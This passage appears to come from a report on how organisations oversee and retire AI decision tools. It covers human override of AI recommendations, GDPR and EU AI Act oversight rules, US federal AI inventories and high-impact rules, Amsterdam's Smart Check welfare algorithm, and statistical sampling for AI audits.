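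Experiments allow researchers to control which outputs are wrong. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from a version of ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for those whose advice had no deliberate errors. The trial was small, and it used written cases, so the doctors couldn't talk to a patient who might have said something that exposed the mistake. It still suggests that an organisation shouldn't treat a training certificate as evidence of a high catch rate.

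A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This fits the arithmetic above, in which A's careful review added errors once the tool was good enough.

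Asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the AI's answer may reduce the bias. It also gives an auditor a better record, since it shows what the reviewer thought independently and whether she then moved towards the right answer or away from it. Reviews take longer, however, because the reviewer has to work through each case as though there were no tool.

### When overrides suggest a faulty system

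Organisations receive conflicting advice about what a good override rate looks like. US bank regulators warned about high rates in SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk. They wrote that frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve the results, are "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment". The guidance is no longer in force, but its reasoning still applies. If most of A's 40 good overrides involve yearly bonuses, the agency should fix how the tool reads bonuses instead of paying A to correct the same mistake every week.

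Testing whether overrides improve results is much more useful than measuring how often they happen. In one study, probation officers overrode more than a tenth of the scores they were given, and the scores were a better guide than the overrides.

Data protection authorities have worried about low override rates. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's regulator, advised that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it, according to a summary in Data Protection Report (2019). *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that both the ICO and its EU counterparts warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions should count as solely automated. An agency with an excellent tool and honest reviewers could fail that test, and B would do better on it the more correct recommendations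 she overrode.

Green argues more broadly against relying on human review. He surveyed 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms, 23 of them laws or bills, and compared the duties they set for reviewers with research on what reviewers can do. He concludes that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that their overrides typically make decisions worse. Explanations of the algorithm's output often don't help and can increase trust in wrong answers. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then rely on the same staff to catch its mistakes.

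Green argues that if reviewers can't provide the protection the rules assume, the rules themselves do harm by making a flawed tool look safe enough to use and shifting blame for its errors to the least powerful people involved. His example is a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial-recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green therefore argues that if officials would trust a tool only if reviewers often overrode it, they should improve it or stop using it.

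The Allegheny study is the most direct evidence against Green's claim about reviewers' abilities. Green mentions it but gives more weight to the larger body of research that found the opposite. The study also shows why case-by-case review can be hard to replace. The county's software fault appeared in live use, so a committee that approved the tool beforehand could not have found it. But Green doesn't propose abolishing human review, and he accepts that better design could improve it by an unknown amount.

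His definition of oversight is also narrow, covering only a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular result. Gaube and colleagues include people who monitor patterns over thousands of cases. A reviewer's failure to spot one wrong income doesn't show that a data team would miss a jump in average income.

Better reviewers would not answer all of Green's objections. He points out that even with perfect overrides, an accurate tool used for an unjust purpose would still do harm, and the overrides might make it harder to oppose. A catch rate cannot settle whether an agency should rank poor families by suspicion at all. Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. A catch rate from a trial on last year's applications would be a good start on that evidence.

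### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a social benefit. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that EU data protection authorities said in 2017 that human involvement must be more than "a token review", so a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score. An organisation may still automate such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person affected explicitly consents.

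The EU's highest court extended the rule in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. A company that only sells scores may therefore fall under Article 22, even though the lender makes the final decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and its duty to tell people how it uses their data, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reported that Uber's systems had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber said it would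 appeal. The fine is partial evidence against Green's argument, since a rule requiring human involvement did expose a company to serious consequences, though only years after the drivers lost their accounts.

The UK has loosened its version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there may make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, which include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply where sensitive data such as health records are involved. The new Article 22A of the UK GDPR defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year and a statutory code of practice after that.

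In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment, the ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most employers told the regulator that their tools only supported managers' decisions, but the evidence often suggested otherwise. In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them.

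The ICO expects a person to be meaningfully involved in the decision about each candidate, but an overall override rate can hide cases where nobody was. Suppose the tool rates 500 of 1,000 candidates red. The manager rejects all 500 at a glance, but reads the other files closely and disagrees with the tool on 50 of them. Her override rate is 5% overall but zero for the red candidates, whose files most needed checking. An outsider should therefore ask for override rates and review times separately for each kind of recommendation.

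Once Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies, providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate. But Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, and a provider can supply a working override button without knowing whether people will use it when they should.

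For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the article generally requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4%. If the same close resemblance misleads them both, the figure could stay near 20%.

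## Retiring AI uses that do not perform

If a tool's results stay poor after repairs and retraining, the organisation can end the use case. Performance-based retirement means permanently ending a use case because its measured results fell short of a standard the organisation set beforehand. At the benefits agency, the committee might decide before launch that the fraud ranking must find irregularities at least twice as often as a random draw of claims. It might also give the vendor one chance to retrain the ranking. Suppose the retrained ranking finds irregularities in 14% of investigations, compared with 11% for a random sample. The ranking needed to reach 22%, so the committee retires it.

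As with a pause, an outsider can check the dates. The standard should come first, then the measurement, then the order to stop. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, told Military Times that organisations should set metrics to help them decide when an AI system no longer meets its objectives and should be retired.

### Endings that have nothing to do with performance

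If the agency replaces its ranking model with the vendor's new one, the use case continues, because software still ranks claims for fraud. The agency has upgraded its tool, even if its inventory marks the old version as retired.

A budget cut, a vendor's bankruptcy or a political dispute can end the use of an AI tool that works well. After Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's software, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies had mentioned Anthropic's Claude 25 times in their 2025 inventories. If they end those uses because of the order, the retirements won't show how well Claude worked.

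Sometimes an agency relabels a tool in daily use as a pilot, or moves it to a lower risk category, instead of retiring it. New scores will then keep appearing in the logs.

Organizations can have mixed motives for retiring an AI tool. A finance director looking for savings may well start with the tool that staff complain about most. An outsider should therefore ask for the last performance figures from before the decision and ask whether anyone used them to make it.

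### Sunk costs and standards set before launch

Suppose the agency has spent €2 million on the fraud ranking. Running it costs another €400,000 a year, and it recovers €250,000 a year more than the old method did, so keeping it loses €150,000 a year. The €2 million is a sunk cost. It should have no bearing on the choice because the agency can't get it back either way.

People often find it hard to disregard money they have already spent. In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked volunteers whether a company should pay to finish a radar-evading plane when a rival was already selling a better one. 85% said yes when they read that the company had already spent 90% of the budget, compared with 17% of those who read about no earlier spending. Personal responsibility makes the problem worse. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students divided a company's research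 money between its divisions. Students whose own earlier choice had turned out badly put more new money into the failing division than students who had inherited the choice from someone else.

The head of the benefits agency's fraud unit proposed the tool, so she is poorly placed to decide whether to retire it. A standard written before launch helps because at that point nobody has spent much money on the tool or defended it to a minister. It also makes it harder for her to argue later that 14% was a respectable result.

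Such a standard can be wrong because the committee expected too much, or because staff need a few months to learn how to use the rankings. A trial period therefore makes sense, and the committee should be able to change the standard afterwards, provided it records its reasons before it sees the next results. Retirement should require stronger evidence than a pause does, because it is harder to reverse.

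### Closing a use case down

Other software may depend on the ranking, so when the agency switches it off, it needs a list of everything that reads the tool's output and a replacement for each. For example, the agency's letter-writing system might use the score to choose between two standard letters, and if the score stops arriving, every claimant could get the wrong one. The agency also needs to tell case handlers how to choose claims without the ranking.

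The tax office should stop sending its nightly file of incomes, since the agency no longer has a reason to receive it, and the vendor should lose its access to claimants' data. But the agency should keep the scores, the logs and a copy of the last model for as long as people can appeal.

The agency can easily forget the people whom the tool has already flagged. If it retires the ranking on 1 June with 600 investigations still open, a handler should review each one, since the agency no longer trusts the tool that prompted it. The handler should close those that rest on little except the score. If the tool treated one group unfairly, the agency may also need to reopen finished cases and write to the people affected.

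Finally, someone has to record why the system was retired. A useful entry would read: "Retired 1 June 2026 by the AI committee. Required rate 22%, measured rate 14% after one retraining. Replaced by manual selection." If the next head of the fraud unit considers buying a similar product, that entry could save the agency another €2 million.

### The US rule for high-impact AI

The US government is the best place to see how AI uses are retired in practice, because its agencies must publish inventories that include retired uses and must stop using certain AI that falls short of minimum requirements. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' management, set these rules in a memo known as M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

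The strictest rules cover high-impact AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, risk assessments in law enforcement and immigration, and the detection of fraud in government services. The benefits agency's ranking would fall under fraud detection. An agency can decide that a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact, but an official must document the decision in writing, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification.

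For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment, with an independent review and the signature of the person accepting the risk;
- monitor the system for declining performance and adverse effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
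- take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all this. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it.

That duty is separate from retiring tools for poor performance. An agency has to stop using even an accurate tool if it lacks an appeal process, but may be able to keep using a poor one with complete paperwork. OMB does require agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but lets them decide what level that is. The impact assessment could supply a standard, since the agency must use it to state the expected benefit, support that claim with metrics or other analysis, and compare the AI with its existing process. If an agency writes there that a tool will halve claim processing time, an outsider can later ask whether it did.

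An agency can keep a non-compliant use running in two ways. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them. People should be able to opt in and out of a pilot where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate waivers, and must track them centrally, certify every year that each is still valid, and report each one to OMB within 30 days. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also required agencies to publish summaries of their waivers by 3 April 2026.

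### What agencies did at the deadline

Many agencies had a lot left to do. MeriTalk reported that, before the deadline, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment. In April 2026, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and compared their old and new inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The table gives the most informative results.

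| Agency | What it did or said | What remained unclear or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Filled in the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Whether poor results played any part |
| State | Listed one high-impact pilot as retired | A spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing; the two remaining high-impact uses had no information on appeals |
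| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short | Which uses these were, since its earlier inventory gave no risk levels |
| NASA | Said it had removed uses that fell short, and kept one high-impact use | The independent review of the one it kept |
| Energy | Moved two uses of Microsoft's Copilot out of the high-impact category | Its reasons; it did not respond to FedScoop |
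| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Moved a records management system out of the high-impact category | Some requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update | Whether they had stopped anything |

The contradiction at the State Department may have an innocent explanation, such as a spokesperson not counting a pilot as a use, but it shows why outsiders should compare the files instead of relying on a statement. The EPA's entry is harder to excuse, because the memo allows a deployed high-impact use to miss a requirement only if the agency has a waiver.

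Waivers were rare. In one of the few, the Energy Department waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department listed the tool as not high-impact, so it wouldn't have needed a waiver. The low number of waivers may mean that agencies with unfinished requirements had neither stopped using the AI nor applied for permission to continue, which makes it less reassuring than it would normally be.

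Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had retired four uses since January. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ended two, the Hurricane Score and a tool for screening job applicants' résumés that it had introduced only in January. The Coast Guard retired software for spotting people in distress in the water, and Customs and Border Protection dropped a programming tool it had listed as not yet deployed.

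Since February 2019, the Hurricane Score had rated immigrants from one to five on the risk that they would stop reporting to ICE while their cases were pending. Outsiders had been asking about it for some time. Fortune (2024) described a letter in which the department's chief AI officer explained the score to Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE as intended. She may be right, but no published error rate or stated reason supports her guess over other explanations, such as public criticism.

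ICE also moved a tool that captures and analyses licence plates back to the pilot stage. The tool had been in operation since September 2025, and all its risk fields were marked "in progress". ICE deleted those fields and gave no reason for the change. If ICE restricted the tool to a small trial rather than just relabelling it, the number of officers using it should have fallen sharply, and the chief AI officer's certificate should be on file.

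Across FedScoop's two reports, agencies retired or rolled back nine identifiable high-impact AI uses: four at the VA, one at State and four at Homeland Security. These and other agencies moved at least five uses out of the high-impact category. Labor and NASA may have ended more without naming them. The deadline seems to have led to far more paperwork than retirements. That provides very little evidence that agencies retire AI that works badly, though it isn't necessarily a failure, because a tool that gains a proper appeal process may be safer than before.

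### Leaving the high-impact category

Reclassifying an AI use can bring an agency into compliance just as retiring it can, but it changes nothing for the people the AI assesses. In the 2025 inventory, agencies labelled 445 uses high-impact and determined that another 110 "presumed high-impact" uses were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

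*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Wirtschafter, Brookings, 2026) matched more than 1,000 individual AI uses by agency and name across 2024 and 2025. Of these, 175 kept a high-risk label, 32 lost it and eight gained one. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded uses included tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies justified the change by saying the AI's output wasn't "the principal basis" for a decision.

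Some of these changes may follow from the rules rather than from any wish to avoid them. Brookings notes that the 2024 inventory used a broader test, covering uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Many of the downgrades are also plausible. Copilot is a general office assistant, and the Energy Department is unlikely to base decisions about people's rights on it. Homeland Security explained one downgrade by describing the system as an advanced search function for visa data. But it gave no reason for downgrading Customs and Border Protection's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool, and it erased the risk information it had previously published for it.

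The Department of Health and Human Services has the government's longest AI inventory, with nearly 450 uses, and calls only two high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found that none of the four uses the department had placed under stricter rules in 2024 still had such a label. One of the four helped staff work through a backlog of reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. In 2024 the tool recommended which reports to handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If the department removed the recommendations, it ended the riskiest part of the use, and the lower rating may be fair. If it only shortened the description, the tool still recommends which reports to handle first. An outsider could find out which is true by looking at a staff member's screen.

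Managers at the benefits agency might argue that case handlers make the decisions, so the ranking isn't a principal basis for them. M-25-21 rules out part of this argument, because a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The agency could similarly test the rest against its records. If 980 of the month's 1,000 investigations began with the ranking, the agency would struggle to name another basis for choosing those people. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

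The set of AI uses that count as high-impact is still changing. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management said that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that in September an inspector general told the Small Business Administration, which had identified no high-impact uses, to classify its AI uses better.

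### What a 9% retirement rate can show

The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, excluding those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, based on OMB's data file, counts 1,479 in pre-deployment, 440 in pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired, and gives no stage for the other 338. The retired uses make up 8.7% of the total, commonly quoted as 9%.

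The retirement rate should be calculated from the 2024 inventory rather than the 2025 total, because OMB defines a retired use as one that the agency reported in the previous year's inventory and has since discontinued. A use that first appeared in 2025 could not count as retired that year. The 2024 inventory contained 2,133 uses, according to FedScoop, and the 314 retired uses are 14.7% of that. The choice of year matters more at the VA, where the 72 retired uses are 20% of the 367 in its 2025 inventory but 32% of the 227 it reported in 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) also puts the share at almost one-third. The VA accounts for nearly a quarter of all the retirements, and the rate for the rest of the government is about 12.7%.

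None of these rates measures how often agencies retire AI for poor performance. OMB's form records when a use became operational, but not when or why it ended. The performance-based rate could be anywhere from zero to about 15% of the previous year's uses, depending on how many of the 314 ended because of poor results. Military Times likewise found that the VA doesn't give reasons for deactivating individual systems.

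Many of the retired uses may never have been in service, since OMB's definition also covers projects that stop during development. One possible example is MARS, a VA tool meant to identify technical support tickets that might involve a risk to patients. In 2024 the VA listed it as "initiated" and warned that a growing number of tickets would make manual review less feasible. A year later it listed MARS as retired. The VA may have found in testing that the tool missed dangerous tickets, or the project may have run out of money. An audit of the decision should also check who reads the tickets now.

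Even if agencies gave reasons for retiring AI uses, a high retirement rate wouldn't necessarily be better than a low one. Suppose two agencies each run 100 AI uses and retire nine for poor performance. At the first agency, ten uses had failed their standards, so it retired 90% of the failures. At the second, 30 had failed, so it retired 30% and left 21 failing tools in use. A third agency that tested everything carefully before launch might have no failures and nothing to retire. An outsider could learn much more from the share of failing uses that an agency ends, and how long it takes, than from the share of all uses it ends, but agencies would first have to publish their standards and results.

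Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact AI uses lacked some of the required information about risk. That share has probably fallen, because Homeland Security filled in most of its missing fields in July. AI Analytics reports that about 71% of high-impact uses have nothing stated about a given safeguard, but this includes uses that agencies haven't deployed, for which OMB doesn't require the information. A blank field also doesn't prove that the agency skipped the work.

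Retired uses are also hard to follow over time. An agency has to list a use as retired only once and can then leave it out. Some agencies don't maintain the identification numbers that would let an outsider distinguish a use that ended from one that was renamed. Other uses disappear from the files without being listed as retired. Homeland Security, for example, gave no explanation when it deleted its entry for AskTSA, an assistant that had helped staff sort travellers' questions since December 2024. Agencies are allowed to remove uses that no longer meet the criteria for inclusion, and they can report 20 common commercial uses, such as generating code, in a collective list. A missing entry is therefore a reason to ask what happened to the use. Outsiders can find missing entries by comparing each year's file with the previous one.

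### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam is a much clearer example of an AI use ending because of measured results. The city built Smart Check, an algorithm that used 15 pieces of data to label welfare applications as worth investigating or not. Staff checked each label before starting an investigation, and a different employee made the final decision on the benefit.

The city hoped that the algorithm would treat groups of applicants more equally than its staff did and lead to fewer unnecessary investigations. When tests revealed bias, the city revised the model, then tried Smart Check on real applications from April to July 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The number of investigations also mostly increased, although the model's main task was to reduce it. The Pulitzer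 Center, which republished an account of the project, reports that the city's pilot showed the system was not "fair and effective".

Outside pressure played a smaller part. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates that advises the city had opposed the project, but the city went ahead with the pilot anyway. When a journalist requested the code and documents in 2023, Lighthouse Reports recalls, officials shared everything requested, apparently because they were confident that the system was fair. They ended Smart Check once their own figures contradicted that belief, long before Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* appeared in 2025. The pilot format probably helped, since it gave the city a fixed date for the decision and few staff depended on the tool.

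Other governments had no such figures, so they couldn't have made the same decision. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

Yet even Amsterdam's public record omits the reason the city retired Smart Check. The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, gives the status as "Out of use" and the end date as September 2023. The rest reads as if it were written before the pilot. In it, the city still describes the model as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate, and promises a decision after the pilot. Another city that consulted only the register could conclude that Smart Check was a success worth copying. The entry also gives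 no numerical standard for the pilot, so readers can't tell from it whether the city set its conditions for success in advance.

### Who ended cancelled systems

Smart Check is one case, and a broader study suggests that public bodies drop automated systems for widely varying reasons. In *Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab examined 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. The reasons included protests, media investigations, court cases and officials' own doubts about whether the systems worked, and several often applied to the same system.

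Of two well-known cancellations, one was due to poor performance and the other to outside pressure. In 2017 the child-welfare agency in Illinois dropped a tool that estimated children's risk of death or serious injury. The tool had rated thousands of children as almost certain to come to harm while giving little warning about some who died, and the agency's director said that it wasn't predicting the bad cases. The deaths had also attracted press attention. In 2020 the UK Home Office abandoned a tool that sorted visa applications by risk, shortly before a court was due to hear a challenge from campaigners who argued that its use of nationality was discriminatory.

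Outside pressure probably plays a smaller role in cancellations of AI tools than the known cases suggest. Lawsuits and newspaper investigations leave public records, while a manager who switches off a disappointing tool may leave none. The known cases could also understate its role, because an agency that gives in to a campaign may prefer to announce that the tool had not met its needs.

Retiring an AI tool is better evidence of an organisation's oversight when its own checks prompted the decision. If a court order or newspaper report ended the use, somebody outside the organisation did the overseeing, and its other tools may be no better watched than before. To credit the organisation, an outsider needs to find an internal record of poor performance that predates the first complaint. The evidence is also stronger if the tool was hard to give up, as a deployed tool with a senior sponsor would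 be. A programming assistant that nobody had started using is easy to give up, and an agency could raise its retirement rate by listing a dozen such tools.

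## Audit readiness and what auditors have found

An outsider can credit an organisation with retiring a bad tool only if someone can produce the internal record that led to the decision. Audit readiness, the fourth marker, is the ability to produce complete, dated evidence of this kind when an examiner asks. The examiner might be a regulator, a court, an inspector general (the internal watchdog of a US government department) or the organisation's own audit team.

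An agency can be ready for an audit and still fail it. Suppose the benefits agency can show within a day that its fraud ranking stayed below its limit for six months and that nobody suspended it. The agency is ready because it can produce the evidence, but that evidence should make it fail the audit. Another agency might pass without being ready because its auditor asked only whether it had an AI policy.

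Neither readiness nor a pass makes a system safe. An agency can keep perfect records of a tool that mostly picks out honest claimants.

### How an examiner tests the records

An examiner at the benefits agency can start with an outcome, such as a letter stopping a claimant's payment, and work backwards. She looks for the handler's decision, then the score, the model version, and the committee's approval of that version. If she can't find one of these, the agency can't fully account for the decision.

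The auditor finds different faults when she works forwards, from invoices to the inventory. She picks out the products that contain AI from last year's software invoices and looks for each one in the inventory. An invoice with no matching entry suggests that the agency bought an AI tool and never listed it, in which case probably nobody rated its risk. She would miss these tools if she started from the inventory, because every system she checked would already be on it.

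The auditor can also repeat a check. If the agency reported that 22% of March's investigations found an irregularity and she gets 17% from the same files, she and the agency may have defined an irregularity differently, or someone may have inflated the figure.

Comparing dates is the easiest test. If the committee approved the tool on 10 May and the logs contain live scores from April, the agency used it without approval. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested dates in this way when it audited the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax service. The auditors found wrong deployment dates in the IRS inventory in late 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The IRS was using those dates to schedule reviews of its AI before a White House deadline, so the errors put it at risk of being late. It corrected them after the auditors pointed them out.

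### Reconstructing one case on demand

In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas proposes a test he calls a proof drill. Staff from several departments get a limited time to reconstruct one recent case in which AI affected the outcome. They must put the evidence into a file that an independent reviewer can follow from start to finish. He suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work, with the limit depending on the risk.

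The file has four required parts:

- an audit trail, with times, of what triggered the case, what the system produced, what people changed and what action followed;
- a record of the system in force, including the model version, its instructions and main settings, and the approval of any material change;
- a chain of reliance, which lists the inputs that shaped the outcome and where they came from;
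- an accountability and learning record, with the named owner, the checks people made, monitoring results for the period, and the reasons for any later changes and who approved them.

Suppose an examiner asks the benefits agency about claim 26-118204, which a handler struck off the fraud list because the tax office's file had counted a yearly bonus as monthly pay. The agency's record includes the times, the model version, the source of the income figure and the handler's reason. It doesn't include the model's settings, which only the vendor has, or whether anyone asked the tax office to correct its file. If the vendor takes three weeks to provide the settings, the agency fails the drill. It also learns that its contract should set a deadline for such requests.

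Bouzoukas treats a failed drill as a sign of a gap that the organisation should fix and retest, not as proof of wrongdoing. He borrows the idea from cybersecurity, where teams run exercises because flaws in a written plan may not show until someone has to use it. He reports no results from organisations that have tried proof drills, so nobody can yet say how often the drills would fail.

The examiner should choose the case at random rather than let the fraud unit choose it. She should also check when each document was created, because 72 hours is long enough for someone to write an explanation that was missing.

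If the agency can't reconstruct 5% of its cases, a drill on one randomly chosen case has a 5% chance of exposing the problem, and a year of monthly drills has a 46% chance. Drills are therefore better for checking whether an organisation can reconstruct cases at all than for measuring how often it fails.

### How many records to check

Suppose that 5% of the agency's override records are defective because they lack a reason or a reviewer. If *d* is the share of defective records and *n* is the number the examiner draws at random, then

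chance of finding no defects = (1 − *d*)^*n*

If 5% of the records are defective, an auditor who samples 25 has a 0.95^25, or about 28%, chance of finding no defects and giving the agency a clean result. For a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, she needs to sample 59 records, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4.

| Share of records that are defective | Chance that 25 records show no defect | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
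|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 20% | 0.4% | 14 |

If an examiner checks *n* random records and finds no defects, they can be 95% confident that the true share of records with defects is below roughly 3/*n*. For 25 records that limit is 12%, so a clean check of 25 files is compatible with about one bad file in nine.

These figures assume that the examiner draws from all the records and that defects are spread among them, but defects are often clustered. If one of the agency's 15 local offices has kept no usable records and the examiner visits three offices chosen at random, she has an 80% chance of missing that office, however many files she reads at the three she visits.

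### Systems missing from the inventory

An examiner who samples only from an inventory can't find the systems it omits. Suppose the benefits agency uses 50 AI systems and lists 40. An examiner who checks all 40 and finds every record in order still knows nothing about the other ten. To find them, she needs a second source, such as invoices, software licences, network traffic or interviews with staff.

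A second source also lets her estimate how many systems are missing from the inventory. If she identifies 20 AI systems from invoices and finds 16 of them in the inventory, the inventory appears to contain about 80% of the total. Since it lists 40, the agency probably has about 50. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a later catch. The estimate will be wrong if purchased systems are more likely to be left out than systems the agency built.

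By reading documents and interviewing officials, GAO found that the IRS's AI inventory, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025, left out some purchased systems. One was the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including with biometrics. IRS officials said they hadn't known that ID.me was using AI. The inventory also left out several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. The investigators' office said that the earlier rules had been unclear about commercial tools and that it planned to add seven uses.

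The inventory may be missing more AI uses. A procurement official told GAO that the IRS had not examined thousands of contract documents for AI. Searching them for keywords is difficult because contracts tend to describe the result an agency wants, not the technology that will deliver it. But an official who had tried it thought it was feasible, and the IRS already owned contract software with an AI search function and had listed it in the inventory.

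The Small Business Administration (SBA) adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes, yet it believed from 2021 to 2023 that it had no AI to report. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, SBA officials said the tool was omitted because they had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office.

State and city governments have had the same trouble with self-reporting. New York Focus found that New York State's inventory, which agencies fill in themselves, lacked several high-profile AI programmes. State auditors have also criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean the city is finding more of its tools, or only that it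 is using more of them.

The public sees even less than auditors do, because 65 of the 126 AI uses in the IRS inventory were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from publication.

### Missing approvals and forgotten decisions

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) requires every system to have an authorisation to operate, in which a senior official accepts its security risks, before anyone uses it. Inspectors searched the department's database of security approvals for all 82 operational AI uses in its 2024 inventory, rather than a sample. In May 2026, the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* reported that 73 of the 82 had no such authorisation. Two of the other nine lacked required documents, so seven had both an authorisation and the required documents.

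The inspectors also chose eight uses whose descriptions suggested a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services, and asked how the department had decided whether they were high-impact. The chief information officer's staff had not carried out or documented the required reviews. Because the inspectors deliberately picked uses that looked risky, this result can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole department, but it is more worrying than the same result would be for low-risk uses.

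Even the figure of 73 may be too low. The department compiles its inventory by asking the owners of AI systems to report them once a year, and the inspectors could not verify that the list was complete.

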